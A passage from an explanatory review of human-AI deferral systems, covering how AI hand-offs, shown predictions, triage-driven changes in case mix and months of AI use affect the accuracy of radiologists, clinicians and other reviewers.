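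Assuming perfect reviewers also overstates the benefit of deferral. In Saketos and colleagues' main experiments, the penalty for a review is a quarter of the penalty for a wrong answer. With no waiting, the system should defer whenever the AI's accuracy is below 75%. If hurried reviewers were right only 90% of the time, the correct threshold would be 65%. Their mistakes would also enter the records the system uses to estimate the AI's accuracy.

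A reviewer's speed isn't constant either. The English mammogram readers sped up during a session, so a limit based on their early pace would be about a quarter too low for the later cases. Deferral may also slow reviewers down, since experts may take longer on questions where the AI has low confidence, as Saketos and colleagues point out. A platform that measured its reviewers' speed on ordinary cases could then defer too many, and in the queue example a small slowdown is enough to double the wait.

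The AI usually has to decide the cases that the remaining staff can't reach. Leitão and colleagues warn that joint training, in which the classifier specialises in the cases it will keep, leaves it poorly prepared for this. In the two-group example, suppose joint training would raise the AI's accuracy from 90% to 92% on group A and lower it from 70% to 50% on group B. While the reviewer is at work, the specialised AI raises the system's accuracy from 90% to 91%. When she is away and the AI has to decide everything, accuracy is 71% instead of 80%. If she is away more than a tenth of the time, the hospital gets more accurate decisions overall from the AI that didn't specialise. Alves and colleagues train their classifier separately for this reason.

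## When people judge differently because the AI handed them the case

A well-rested reviewer with no queue may still judge a case differently because it came from an AI. She knows the AI declined to decide it, and she may also see what the AI would have answered. Most evaluations of deferral assume neither affects her judgment.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) explain that these evaluations are mostly simulations. The simulations reuse decisions that people made without AI, as Leibig and colleagues' mammography study did.

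The premise of the simulation is that people will be just as accurate on the deferred cases once the system is running. In the two-group example, the AI handles group A and defers group B to the radiologist, who was 90% accurate on B in her past records. The simulated accuracy is 90% overall. If receiving the scans from an AI lowered her accuracy on B to 80%, the team's actual accuracy would be 85%, no better than the radiologist working alone. If it raised her accuracy to 95%, the team would reach 92.5%.

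A false premise affects the deferral rule too, because the rule is trained on the same records used for the evaluation. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, challenge the premise by changing the mix of cases people see. Other experiments keep the cases the same and change what people learn about the AI's decision.

### A deferral notice and an AI prediction

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, most of which contain no animal. An AI separates the empty images from the rest and defers about 1% of all images to a person. The researchers estimate that this would cut the human work from 302 hours a month to about three. In a simulation using labels that volunteers had already given, the AI and a volunteer together did better than either the AI or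 a single volunteer alone.

The researchers then recruited 198 people online, showed each of them 80 deferred images and asked whether an animal was present. Each person saw 20 images with no message, 20 with a notice that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction and 20 with both. The AI was right on 40 of the 80 images.

| Message with the image | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
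| Deferral notice | 61.9% |
| AI's prediction | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

The last two figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues report over pairs of conditions. The notice by itself raised accuracy by 3.5 points. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on average, with or without the notice.

Bondi and colleagues suspect that the notice made people expect a difficult image and concentrate harder, though they did not measure how long people looked. The benefit might not last in practice. Participants saw the notice on only half the images and did not know that the AI had deferred all 80, so the notice made some images stand out. A ranger who receives only deferred images would see it every time and might soon ignore it.

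Showing people the AI's prediction did harm because they gained less from correct predictions than they lost from wrong ones. It raised their accuracy by 5.1 points when the AI was right, but lowered it by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong, to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing. This seems to be because the same images were difficult for both people and the AI. Without any message, people already agreed with the AI on 69.6% of the images it got right, but on only 44.9% of those it got wrong, so correct predictions had fewer answers to change.

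These figures give a rough idea of when showing the prediction would help. If the AI is right on a share p of the deferred images, the prediction changes people's accuracy, in points, by

5.1 × p − 8.7 × (1 − p)

which is positive only if p is above 63%. The AI was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of all those it deferred. At 57.7%, showing the prediction would cost about 0.7 points, less than in the experiment but still a loss. A good deferral rule tends to create this problem, because it hands over the cases on which the AI's advice is least reliable.

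Automation bias, or relying too much on wrong AI advice, is a particular risk on deferred cases if people base their trust on the AI's overall record. The experiment may have encouraged this, since the AI was right on nine of the ten practice images. Professionals can also misjudge how much an AI's opinion adds to their own. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight overall, but treated them as independent of their own information. If the same faint shadow has misled both the radiologist and the AI, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

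### When clinicians take silence for "no disease"

Hiding an AI's prediction might keep it from misleading people. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states, who read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) can cause this condition, alone or together. Each has its own standard treatment, so every patient required three decisions. The AI gave a separate score for each disease and could withhold one while showing the others. When it withheld a score, the clinician saw "the model defers to you" instead.

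Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw all of the AI's scores. For the others, the AI withheld a set of scores that the researchers knew were mostly wrong. The table covers only the decisions affected by these scores, on which the AI was right about 10% of the time.

| | No AI | AI shows its score | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
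| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

A simulation would have assumed 62% accuracy on the deferred decisions, but the clinicians achieved 55%. That drop could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments, from 31% to 42%, was statistically significant. Hiding the bad scores prevented the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in these patients.

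The cases without AI always came first, so the order could explain part of the change. But the rate of unneeded treatments barely changed, and it would have fallen too if clinicians had selected fewer treatments because they were hurrying towards the end of the survey.

One likely explanation is that clinicians read a deferral as a sign that the disease was absent. Before continuing, those in the deferral group had to confirm that a deferral meant the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but selecting the right answer once may not have been enough to change how they read the screen. The scores that remained visible may also have drawn attention to the other diseases. If the AI rates pneumonia as likely and defers on heart failure, a clinician may diagnose pneumonia without considering heart failure, although the patient can have both.

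An AI's deferral can be a reason for more suspicion. Suppose 10 of 100 patients have heart failure. An AI confidently clears 80 patients, one of whom has it, and confidently flags five, four of whom have it. It defers on the remaining 15, five of whom have it. A deferred patient then has a one-in-three chance of heart failure, compared with one in ten before the AI's assessment.

Clinicians rated cases as slightly more difficult when the AI deferred than when there was no AI (1.27 against 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 4). In the camera-trap experiment, expecting a difficult image was thought to have made people more accurate, but it did not prevent the clinicians' extra misses.

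The effect also seemed to depend on experience with clinical decision support tools. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used one in their practice, the share of missed treatments was 13 points higher when the AI deferred than with no AI. Among the 78 who had, it was only 2 points higher. Jabbour and colleagues did not test this exploratory comparison for statistical significance, and only 37 of the 78 were in the deferral group.

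The experienced clinicians were also older, more often men, and more often physicians than nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Their profession probably doesn't explain the difference, because misses rose about as much among physicians (11 points) as among the others (10 points). Age might explain it, or whatever had led some clinicians to use such tools. If experience itself is responsible, people's reaction to deferral changes as they get used to it, even if their medical skill stays the same. A deferral rule that a hospital adjusted to clinicians' behaviour in the first month could then be outdated a few months later.

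### Missing marks on mammograms

An AI that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram gives no assessment of the areas it leaves unmarked. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied ten experienced readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme in *Automation bias in action*. The readers judged 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with AI marks. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, among them 14 cancers the AI had missed.

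The median reader found 71% of those 14 cancers (about ten) without AI, but only 39% (five to six) with it. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked at slightly fewer points per second in these cases. The AI had not deferred these cases, but the readers seem to have been reassured by the lack of a mark, much as the clinicians may have been by a withheld score.

Another result doesn't fit simple automation bias. The AI had also wrongly marked 14 cases without cancer as suspicious. The share of these that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%, whereas just following the AI would have lowered it. Both changes would make sense if the readers had become less willing to recall anyone. All of them used the AI in the second round, so the study can't separate the effect of the AI from that of reading the cases again.

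The scores beside the marks may also have mattered. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, which covers the full study published in *Radiology* in July 2026, shows a healthy woman's mammogram with three AI marks scored 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers had wrongly flagged it without AI, but only two did with the marks. The low scores may have reassured readers even though the AI had marked the areas.

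AI marks can also help. RSNA (2025) describes an eye-tracking study in which AI support made radiologists more accurate and drew their attention to suspicious areas. Taib and colleagues chose a test set in which the AI was wrong on 28 of 60 cases, so their results show how badly AI errors can mislead readers, not how AI affects accuracy in routine practice.

### Radiologists who switched viewers

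In daily work, people may also react to an AI in ways that have little to do with trust. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites that tested Vara's system in routine use. Two radiologists read each exam, and each could choose between a viewer with AI support and their usual software. The list of exams waiting to be read already showed which ones the AI had tagged as normal.

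Some radiologists read the exams tagged as normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. As a result, 59.4% of exams in the AI group had a normal tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues call this "reading behaviour bias". Its causes were mostly practical. For part of the study, the AI viewer could not zoom in on all four images of an exam at once. Radiologists also found it easier to discuss a suspicious exam with colleagues if everyone had marked it in the same software. Nobody could have predicted this behaviour from records made before the AI was introduced.

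Switching also removed a safeguard. If a radiologist called an exam normal and the AI rated it highly suspicious, the AI viewer displayed an alert. These alerts led to the diagnosis of 204 cancers. In the control group, the AI rated 3,140 exams as suspicious enough for an alert, but neither radiologist used a viewer that could show one.

The bias also made the two groups hard to compare, because the control group contained more of the suspicious exams. Before correction, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis to correct for this. They estimated each exam's chance of being in the AI group from its AI tag and the pair of radiologists who read it, and gave the most weight to exams that could easily have been in either group. The corrected rates were 6.7 and 5.7, a difference of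 17.6%. The correction assumes that the tag and the pair of radiologists account for the choice of viewer. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a made-up intervention that should have had no effect, the difference was 0.8%, but the margin of error was about 11 points either way.

PRAIM also gives some support to simulations. In Leibig and colleagues' simulation, such a system found more cancers without raising more false alarms, and the same happened in PRAIM even though the radiologists behaved in unexpected ways. However, radiologists in PRAIM still read every exam. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if the AI had decided all the exams it tagged as normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group and recalls 15.0% lower. That calculation reuses decisions that radiologists made while the exams tagged as normal were still on their lists, so it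 again assumes that they would judge the remaining exams the same way without them.

### Whether better design can reduce the effect

These reactions may depend heavily on what the system shows people and how it prepares them. If so, deferral could work about as well as simulations suggest, as long as hospitals hide predictions that might mislead, word the notice carefully and train their staff. The evidence for each of these measures is mixed.

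Hiding the prediction helped in the camera-trap experiment and prevented unneeded treatments in the clinical one, but it isn't always best. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, found that always showing an AI's prediction lowered people's accuracy at spotting fraudulent emails from about 79% to 76%. On distorted photographs, showing a list of labels the AI considered plausible raised accuracy from about 77% to 85%. The researchers trained a system to estimate a person's chance of error with and without the AI's information, and to show that information only where it should help. On emails, accuracy reached about 81% when the system could show the prediction in at most 30% of cases. The person decided every case in these tests, but a deferral system could use the same comparison.

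The expert's chance of being right then becomes e(x, s), where s is the message that comes with case x. The system picks the message that maximizes e(x, s) and defers if that maximum is at least the AI's own chance of being right. In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) develop a general method for making both choices together and test it on a simulator fitted to real people's responses to AI advice. On a sarcasm-detection task, one version got 80.6% right while consulting people on about 10% of cases, compared with 77.6% for the AI alone. On an art task, it did no better than the AI alone.

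The method's guarantee requires past data in which every message had some chance of appearing with every kind of case. Hospital records from before the AI arrived contain no messages, so they don't meet this requirement. The guarantee also assumes that people keep responding to each message the same way, which may be untrue if clinicians get used to deferral.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, provide the best evidence that designers can predict such reactions. They measured how people responded to AI predictions in an online fact-checking task and used the results to accurately forecast how new ways of dividing the work would perform. People made less effort when the AI seemed confident. Even so, the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and show its prediction on the ones it handed over. Showing the prediction added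 almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way, so hiding it would have done little harm in that task.

Researchers have studied the wording of the notice less. A short notice helped in the camera-trap experiment, but a carefully explained one failed in the clinical experiment. Requiring a separate judgment on each disease may not be enough either, since the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had to rate the likelihood of all three before choosing treatments. In some tasks, telling people that the AI delegated the work may not matter. The review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) cites an experiment in which people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI delegated work to them, whether or not they knew it had.

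Jabbour and colleagues suggest that formal training could reduce the missed treatments, and the smaller effect among experienced clinicians is consistent with that. But none of these experiments compared trained clinicians with untrained ones. General medical expertise may not be enough, since Imaging Technology News (2023) reports a study in which wrong AI advice worsened the performance of mammogram readers at every level of expertise. Training would probably have to cover what a deferral means and how often the AI is wrong on the cases it hands over.

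Another option may be to change when people see the AI's opinion. In PRAIM, the alert appeared only after a radiologist had called an exam normal, so she had already formed her own judgment.

A hospital could test such designs on its own staff instead of relying on the premise, but it would need many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misses from 31% to 42%, it would need roughly 300 decisions about patients with the disease in each test condition. In PRAIM, about 14 in every 1,000 exams without a normal tag led to a cancer diagnosis, so 300 cancers would take around 21,000 such exams per condition. One radiologist would need years to read that many, and her reaction could change in the meantime. The hospital would have to pool results from many radiologists, which would measure their average reaction rather than any one radiologist's.

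## When the AI removes the easy cases and the expert sees a different mix

A radiologist may read scans differently after an AI has sorted them, even if she doesn't know it has. Once the AI has removed most of the normal scans, cancers are more common among the rest. People are more likely to flag the same image when positives are common, so they miss a smaller share of the positives but raise more false alarms. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

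*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In each, people searched images for a target, such as a weapon in a bag or a tumour in a scan. Targets appeared in about half of the images in one condition and in far fewer in the other. Rarity alone can raise the share of missed targets from 10% to 30% or 40% in such experiments. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one, but on average they were just as good at telling images with a target from those without. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. These shifts in willingness were larger in small studies than in big ones, so the published average may be somewhat too high.

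Deferral can change prevalence without being designed to. Pesenti and colleagues trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays, about 3% of which showed a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). When the AI decided 90% of all cases, the 10% it deferred included between 38% and 48% of the X-rays showing a collapsed lung. Collapsed lungs were therefore about four to five times as common among the deferred X-rays as among all of them.

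### Where an ideal reader puts the threshold

Signal detection theory explains the effect with a simple model. Each scan gives the radiologist some evidence for cancer, and she flags the scan if the evidence exceeds her threshold t. Among healthy women, the evidence follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among women with cancer, it follows the same curve shifted up by d′, her discriminability. Her sensitivity is the share of cancers she flags, and her specificity is the share of healthy women she clears. If she lowers t, her sensitivity rises and her specificity falls, but her ability to tell the two groups apart doesn't change.

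The best threshold depends on the prevalence p and on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. If one miss is as bad as w false alarms, an ideal reader sets

t = d′/2 + (1/d′) · ln( (1 − p) / (p · w) )

Suppose a hospital screens 3,000 women, of whom 21 have cancer, so prevalence is 0.7%. The AI clears 2,000 of the healthy women and sends the other 1,000 scans to the radiologist. She now sees 21 cancers in 1,000 scans, or 2.1%. With a discriminability of 2, her best threshold falls by

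½ · [ ln(0.993 / 0.007) − ln(0.979 / 0.021) ] ≈ 0.56

standard deviations, whatever the value of w. If a miss counts as 40 false alarms, her sensitivity rises from 64% to 82% and her specificity falls from 95% to 86%.

The tripling of prevalence is realistic. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, describe a screening programme in Córdoba, Spain, where an AI rated 66% of 11,998 exams as low risk. Those exams contained only one of the 108 cancers that the programme found. (Cancers that the radiologists missed don't appear in these figures.)

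Whether the radiologist should lower her threshold by 0.56 depends on how the AI chose the scans it removed. The calculation assumes that the normal scans it removed looked the same to her as the normal scans it kept. If the AI instead relies on the same evidence she does and removes the scans with the least evidence of cancer, the scans near her threshold are the same as before, with the same share of cancers, so she should leave her threshold where it was.

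Lowering the threshold by 0.56 adds about 23 false alarms for each extra cancer found under the first assumption, and about 71 under the second. If a missed cancer counts as much as 40 false alarms, the change is worthwhile only under the first. A real AI is presumably somewhere in between. The radiologist can notice that cancers have become more common, but she can't tell from that alone how far to move her threshold.

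### The same scans in ordinary screening and in a test

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured the prevalence effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, under fictitious names and records, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. Each case went to one radiologist, and cancer prevalence stayed at about 1%. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in a session of about three hours, where prevalence was 50%.

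The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the test session. In the test, all six readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. False alarms rose from 20% to 27%, a difference that could be due to chance.

In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) found larger differences. They selected 758 mammograms from a Swedish screening programme, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists read them in the usual way, with two readings per scan and a discussion of any scan that either reader flagged. Nobody told them how many of the women had cancer. They read the set once without AI and again at least six weeks later with AI scores and marks. The table compares these results with the decisions made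 in the original screening. The last column is calculated from sensitivity and specificity using the signal-detection model.

| Study and setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Implied discriminability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues, clinic | 70% | 80% | 1.4 |
| Evans and colleagues, test session | 88% | 73% | 1.8 |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, original screening | 61% | 98% | 2.4 |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, test without AI | 81% | 67% | 1.3 |
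| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, test with AI | 75% | 86% | 1.8 |

If readers had changed only their threshold, discriminability would be the same in both settings of each study. In the American hospital it seems to have been higher in the test, perhaps because the radiologists knew they were in a study. In the Swedish study it was much lower in the test. With the original discriminability of 2.4, readers could have found 81% of the cancers and still cleared about 94% of the healthy women, so a lower threshold explains only a small part of the drop to 67% of healthy women cleared. The test readers were also different from the original readers, and they had no earlier mammograms, biopsy history or reported symptoms. Any of these differences could have made healthy women harder to clear.

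Both studies still point to a lower threshold when cancers are common, but real readers seem to lower it less than an ideal reader would. When prevalence rises from 1% to 50%, an ideal reader with a discriminability of 2 lowers the threshold by 2.3 standard deviations. The error rates that Evans and colleagues measured correspond to a shift of about 0.4, roughly a fifth as much. If triage also shifted readers' thresholds by a fifth of the ideal amount, the radiologist in the example would find 68% of the cancers instead of 64%, and her specificity would fall from 95% to 94%.

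Even that is a guess, because hardly anyone has studied such small changes in prevalence. Most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues analysed compared about 50% with 2% to 5%. Evans and colleagues' insertions also tripled prevalence in the clinic, from 0.3% to 1%. They considered this change too small to affect the readers, although an ideal reader would have responded with a shift of about 0.6 standard deviations.

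### An experiment in which the effect reversed

Pesenti and colleagues found that people did worst on the common kind of case, whereas the usual prevalence effect would have made them worst on the rare kind. They asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or non-smooth, all drawn from images that a deferral rule had handed over. One group saw equal numbers of each kind, one saw 90% smooth galaxies, and one saw 90% non-smooth. People were 72% accurate on smooth galaxies when these made up half of the images, but 62% accurate when they made up 90%. Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies also fell when they were common.

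Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expected a more even split. Students taking a multiple-choice test sometimes doubt a correct answer because it would be the fourth "B" in a row, and people may have doubted correct answers about the galaxies for a similar reason. In the uneven groups, the longer someone had given the same answer, the more likely they were to be wrong when they switched. This explanation is tentative because the analysis was exploratory.

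The participants received no feedback on whether their answers were right, which may also have mattered. Caruso and colleagues found a larger prevalence effect when people received feedback after every image. They also describe classification experiments in which people who received no feedback applied a category more broadly as it became rarer. In search tasks, withholding feedback has usually weakened the prevalence effect without reversing it.

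Radiologists are somewhere in between. They may learn the biopsy results of women they recalled, but a missed cancer can take years to be discovered. The results from the American hospital suggest that the usual effect holds for mammograms. But a content moderator who never hears whether a decision was right might react more like the people classifying galaxies.

### A screening trial that removed the low-risk scans

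The largest test of such a system is AITIC, a trial that Esperanza Elías-Cabot led in Córdoba. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) gives the results for 31,301 women. Each woman's exam went through two procedures in parallel. In the standard procedure, two radiologists independently read every exam without AI. In the other, the AI cleared low-risk exams with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

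| | Standard reading | AI triage and support | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 | +15.2% |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% | +14.8% |
| Radiologists' workload | | | −63.6% |

The recall percentages come from Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The trial was designed to show that recalls would not rise by more than an accepted margin, but it did not show this. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is 9.0% to 20.6%.

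Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled earlier studies, most of them retrospective simulations, and found 11% fewer recalls with AI triage. Such simulations reuse old decisions, so clearing the low-risk scans can only remove false alarms. Real readers can add false alarms by flagging more of the scans that remain. The Córdoba programme is particularly vulnerable to these extra recalls because it recalls a woman whenever either reader flags her scan, with no discussion to filter out doubtful cases.

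A lower threshold would produce more cancer detections and more recalls. But the AI procedure both removed the low-risk scans and marked suspicious areas on the rest, and the marks could raise both figures without any change in the mix. Because every exam went through both procedures, differences between the women can't explain the result, but the pairing doesn't separate the effect of removing scans from the effect of the marks. Separating them would take another set of readings, in which radiologists either saw the AI's marks on all scans or read the reduced list without marks.

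The programme had already tried something close to the first of these. For a year before the trial, its radiologists read every exam with AI support, and Elías-Cabot and colleagues compared the results with matched exams from the year before. Recalls rose from 5.4% to 6.1%, the same 0.7 points as in the trial, and cancers found rose from 5.8 to 9.0 per 1,000. AI support might therefore account for the trial's whole increase in recalls. The comparison is weaker than a trial because the year without AI began in March 2020, when the pandemic may have affected who came for screening.

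The trial's results also depended on the type of image. Women had either ordinary digital mammography or tomosynthesis, which images the breast in thin slices. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)* describes this assignment as random. With mammography, the AI procedure found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and raised the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, detection and recall rates stayed stable.

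A change in the mix can't easily explain this by itself, since the workload fell by about the same amount for both (62.1% and 65.5%). One possibility is that slices make cancers easier to tell from overlapping tissue. With a discriminability of 3 instead of 2, the ideal threshold in the earlier example would fall by only 0.37, and false alarms would rise by about 3 percentage points instead of 9. The AI's marks might also add less when the images are clearer.

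Neither explanation fits the programme's earlier year with AI support, when recalls rose more with tomosynthesis (by 0.8 points) than with mammography (by 0.4 points, which could be chance). The reason for the difference is still unknown, and the trial's researchers have called for more work on how the AI performs with tomosynthesis.

### How a change in the mix misleads a deferral rule

The expert's accuracy on the full mix of cases doesn't reliably predict her accuracy on the deferred ones. A rule that works case by case can allow for harder cases and more positives, but it can't allow for a change in her threshold, which leads her to give different answers to the same scans. Her chance of being right then depends on both the scan x and the prevalence p among the cases the rule defers to her, so it becomes e(x, p).

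In the example, the radiologist was right on 94.7% of all scans before the AI arrived. On the deferred scans, she would be right 94.2% of the time if she kept her old threshold, but only 85.8% if she lowered it as an ideal reader would, because the additional false alarms would far outnumber the additional cancers she caught. The lower threshold is still better by her own standard, under which a miss is as bad as 40 false alarms. Her errors per 1,000 deferred scans would be as bad as 287 false alarms, down from 350 with the old threshold.

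A system that counts all errors equally would treat this as a decline and take scans back from her. If it took back mostly normal ones, prevalence on her list would rise further and she might lower her threshold again. The hospital can avoid this by weighting misses and false alarms differently in the combined loss and estimating her sensitivity and specificity separately.

The shift can also go the other way, leaving a reader with a mix that contains fewer cancers. In the Córdoba data, the low-risk exams contained about one detected cancer per 8,000 exams. The Swedish MASAI trial used a milder design in which one reader still checks low-risk scans. If a hospital put these scans on a separate list, that reader might become too willing to clear them. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect lower sensitivity on such lists.

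### Restoring the mix or recalibrating the reader

The most direct remedy is to return some ordinary cases to the expert. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, suggest giving radiologists mixed lists or a random selection of normal X-rays, partly to keep their thresholds steady and partly to keep them in practice on easy cases. They did not test the idea, and it uses up some of the time the AI saves. In the example, returning 500 of the 2,000 cleared scans would give the radiologist 50% more scans to read, but prevalence would still be 1.4%, twice the original level, and the ideal threshold would still be 0.35 below its old position. The radiologist would have to read every scan to restore the original mix completely.

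Researchers have tested the reverse, adding known positives to a list where they are rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter that appeared in 10% of 250 displays. The students found more of the rare targets, without raising more false alarms, when the researchers added 50 displays that always contained the letter and gave feedback after each one. But the benefit was largely limited to targets that resembled the added ones. Airports already use a similar system that inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

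Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, got a less encouraging result. They compared two readings of each image with a single reading by someone who also saw many added targets, which raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. With simulated tumours, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and discriminability did not convincingly improve. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Added positives might still be useful on a low-risk list, where readers may flag too little, but on a list of deferred scans they would lower the threshold for flagging even further.

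Feedback can also move the threshold. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) asked people with no medical training to look for cancers in mammograms, 4% of which contained one. They falsely told some participants that they were missing about 40% of the cancers, twice as many as most people. Those participants then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and their discriminability did not change. Telling others that they were doing better than average had no detectable effect. A hospital couldn't deceive its radiologists like this. After triage, it would also more often want to reduce false alarms, which neither message did.

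Seeing the AI's scores might help with that. In the Swedish study, the researchers had set the AI's cut-off to match the specificity of radiologists in ordinary screening. When readers could see its scores, their specificity rose from 67% to 86%, but their sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%. They cleared many healthy women they had flagged without AI, but they also missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed. The implied discriminability rose too, so the scores did more than return the readers' threshold to its old position. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much a missed cancer counts.

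Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, but they have not tested this. Even a radiologist who has been told might find it hard to use one threshold for deferred scans and another for ordinary ones. Son, Park and Hyun (2016), in *Separating Decision Criteria Between Two Independent Visual Searches Is Difficult*, had people alternate between two search tasks. The prevalence of targets in one task affected decisions in the other when the items looked alike, as the mammograms on two lists would.

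If the threshold is hard to control, the hospital can still measure the radiologist's accuracy on the mix she sees. At a prevalence of 2.1%, a test set would need about 2,400 scans to include 50 cancers, and a set with extra cancers would change how she reads. Evans and colleagues' method avoids both problems by slipping known cases into the daily work a few at a time. They suggest using it for routine quality checks, although their study required invented patient records and safeguards to keep the test cases out of official reports.

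## When skills and habits change over months of working with AI

A radiologist's threshold can shift as soon as the mix of scans on her list changes. Her skill changes more slowly, over months of working with an AI, and can improve or decline. She may lose a skill she once had, which researchers call deskilling. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, attributes this to a long series of delegations, each of which may have been reasonable. A trainee may never acquire the skill, because the AI does the work she would have learned from. A doctor may also learn from the AI, for instance by noticing what it marks and looking for the same things when it is off.

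### Unassisted colonoscopy before and after AI

The most informative studies come from colonoscopy, where an AI marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% in the three months after.

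On days with AI, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures. Someone who looked only at the later months would conclude that AI raised detection by 2.9 percentage points, even though detection was still lower than before AI was introduced.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. Six had already performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven between 100 and 1,000. The AI helped the less experienced group, raising its detection rate from 31.9% to 39.5%, but did not help the more experienced group. After the AI was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting level.

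| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues, experienced | Pedersen and colleagues, less experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a detection | An adenoma or cancer | A polyp of at least 5 mm | A polyp of at least 5 mm |
| When doctors worked without AI | On some days, using AI on others | After the AI's removal | After the AI's removal |
| Procedures without AI, before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,075 and 1,045 | 678 and 476 |
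| Detection rate before | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Detection rate after | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

An odds ratio of 1 means no change, and a lower ratio means detection fell. In the last column, the rate rose by more than four points while the odds ratio stayed near 1, because the doctors with high detection rates performed most of the procedures in the last phase. Even if each doctor had kept their original rate, the group's rate would have risen to 35.8%.

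### What the Norwegian study can exclude

For the experienced doctors, an odds ratio at the bottom of the interval (0.76) would mean detection fell from 28.3% to about 23%. The study therefore makes a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely, but a five-point loss remains possible. The Polish and Norwegian intervals also overlap. If the true effects were equal, chance would produce a gap this large between the two odds ratios about 7% of the time.

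Pedersen and colleagues planned for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change, later raised to 87%, but those figures apply only to the two groups of doctors combined. With the procedures they actually collected, the chance of detecting a five-point fall after the AI's removal was about 75% for the experienced doctors and 45% for the less experienced ones. The less experienced doctors were also still learning, and their last phase came an average of 17 months after their first, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss.

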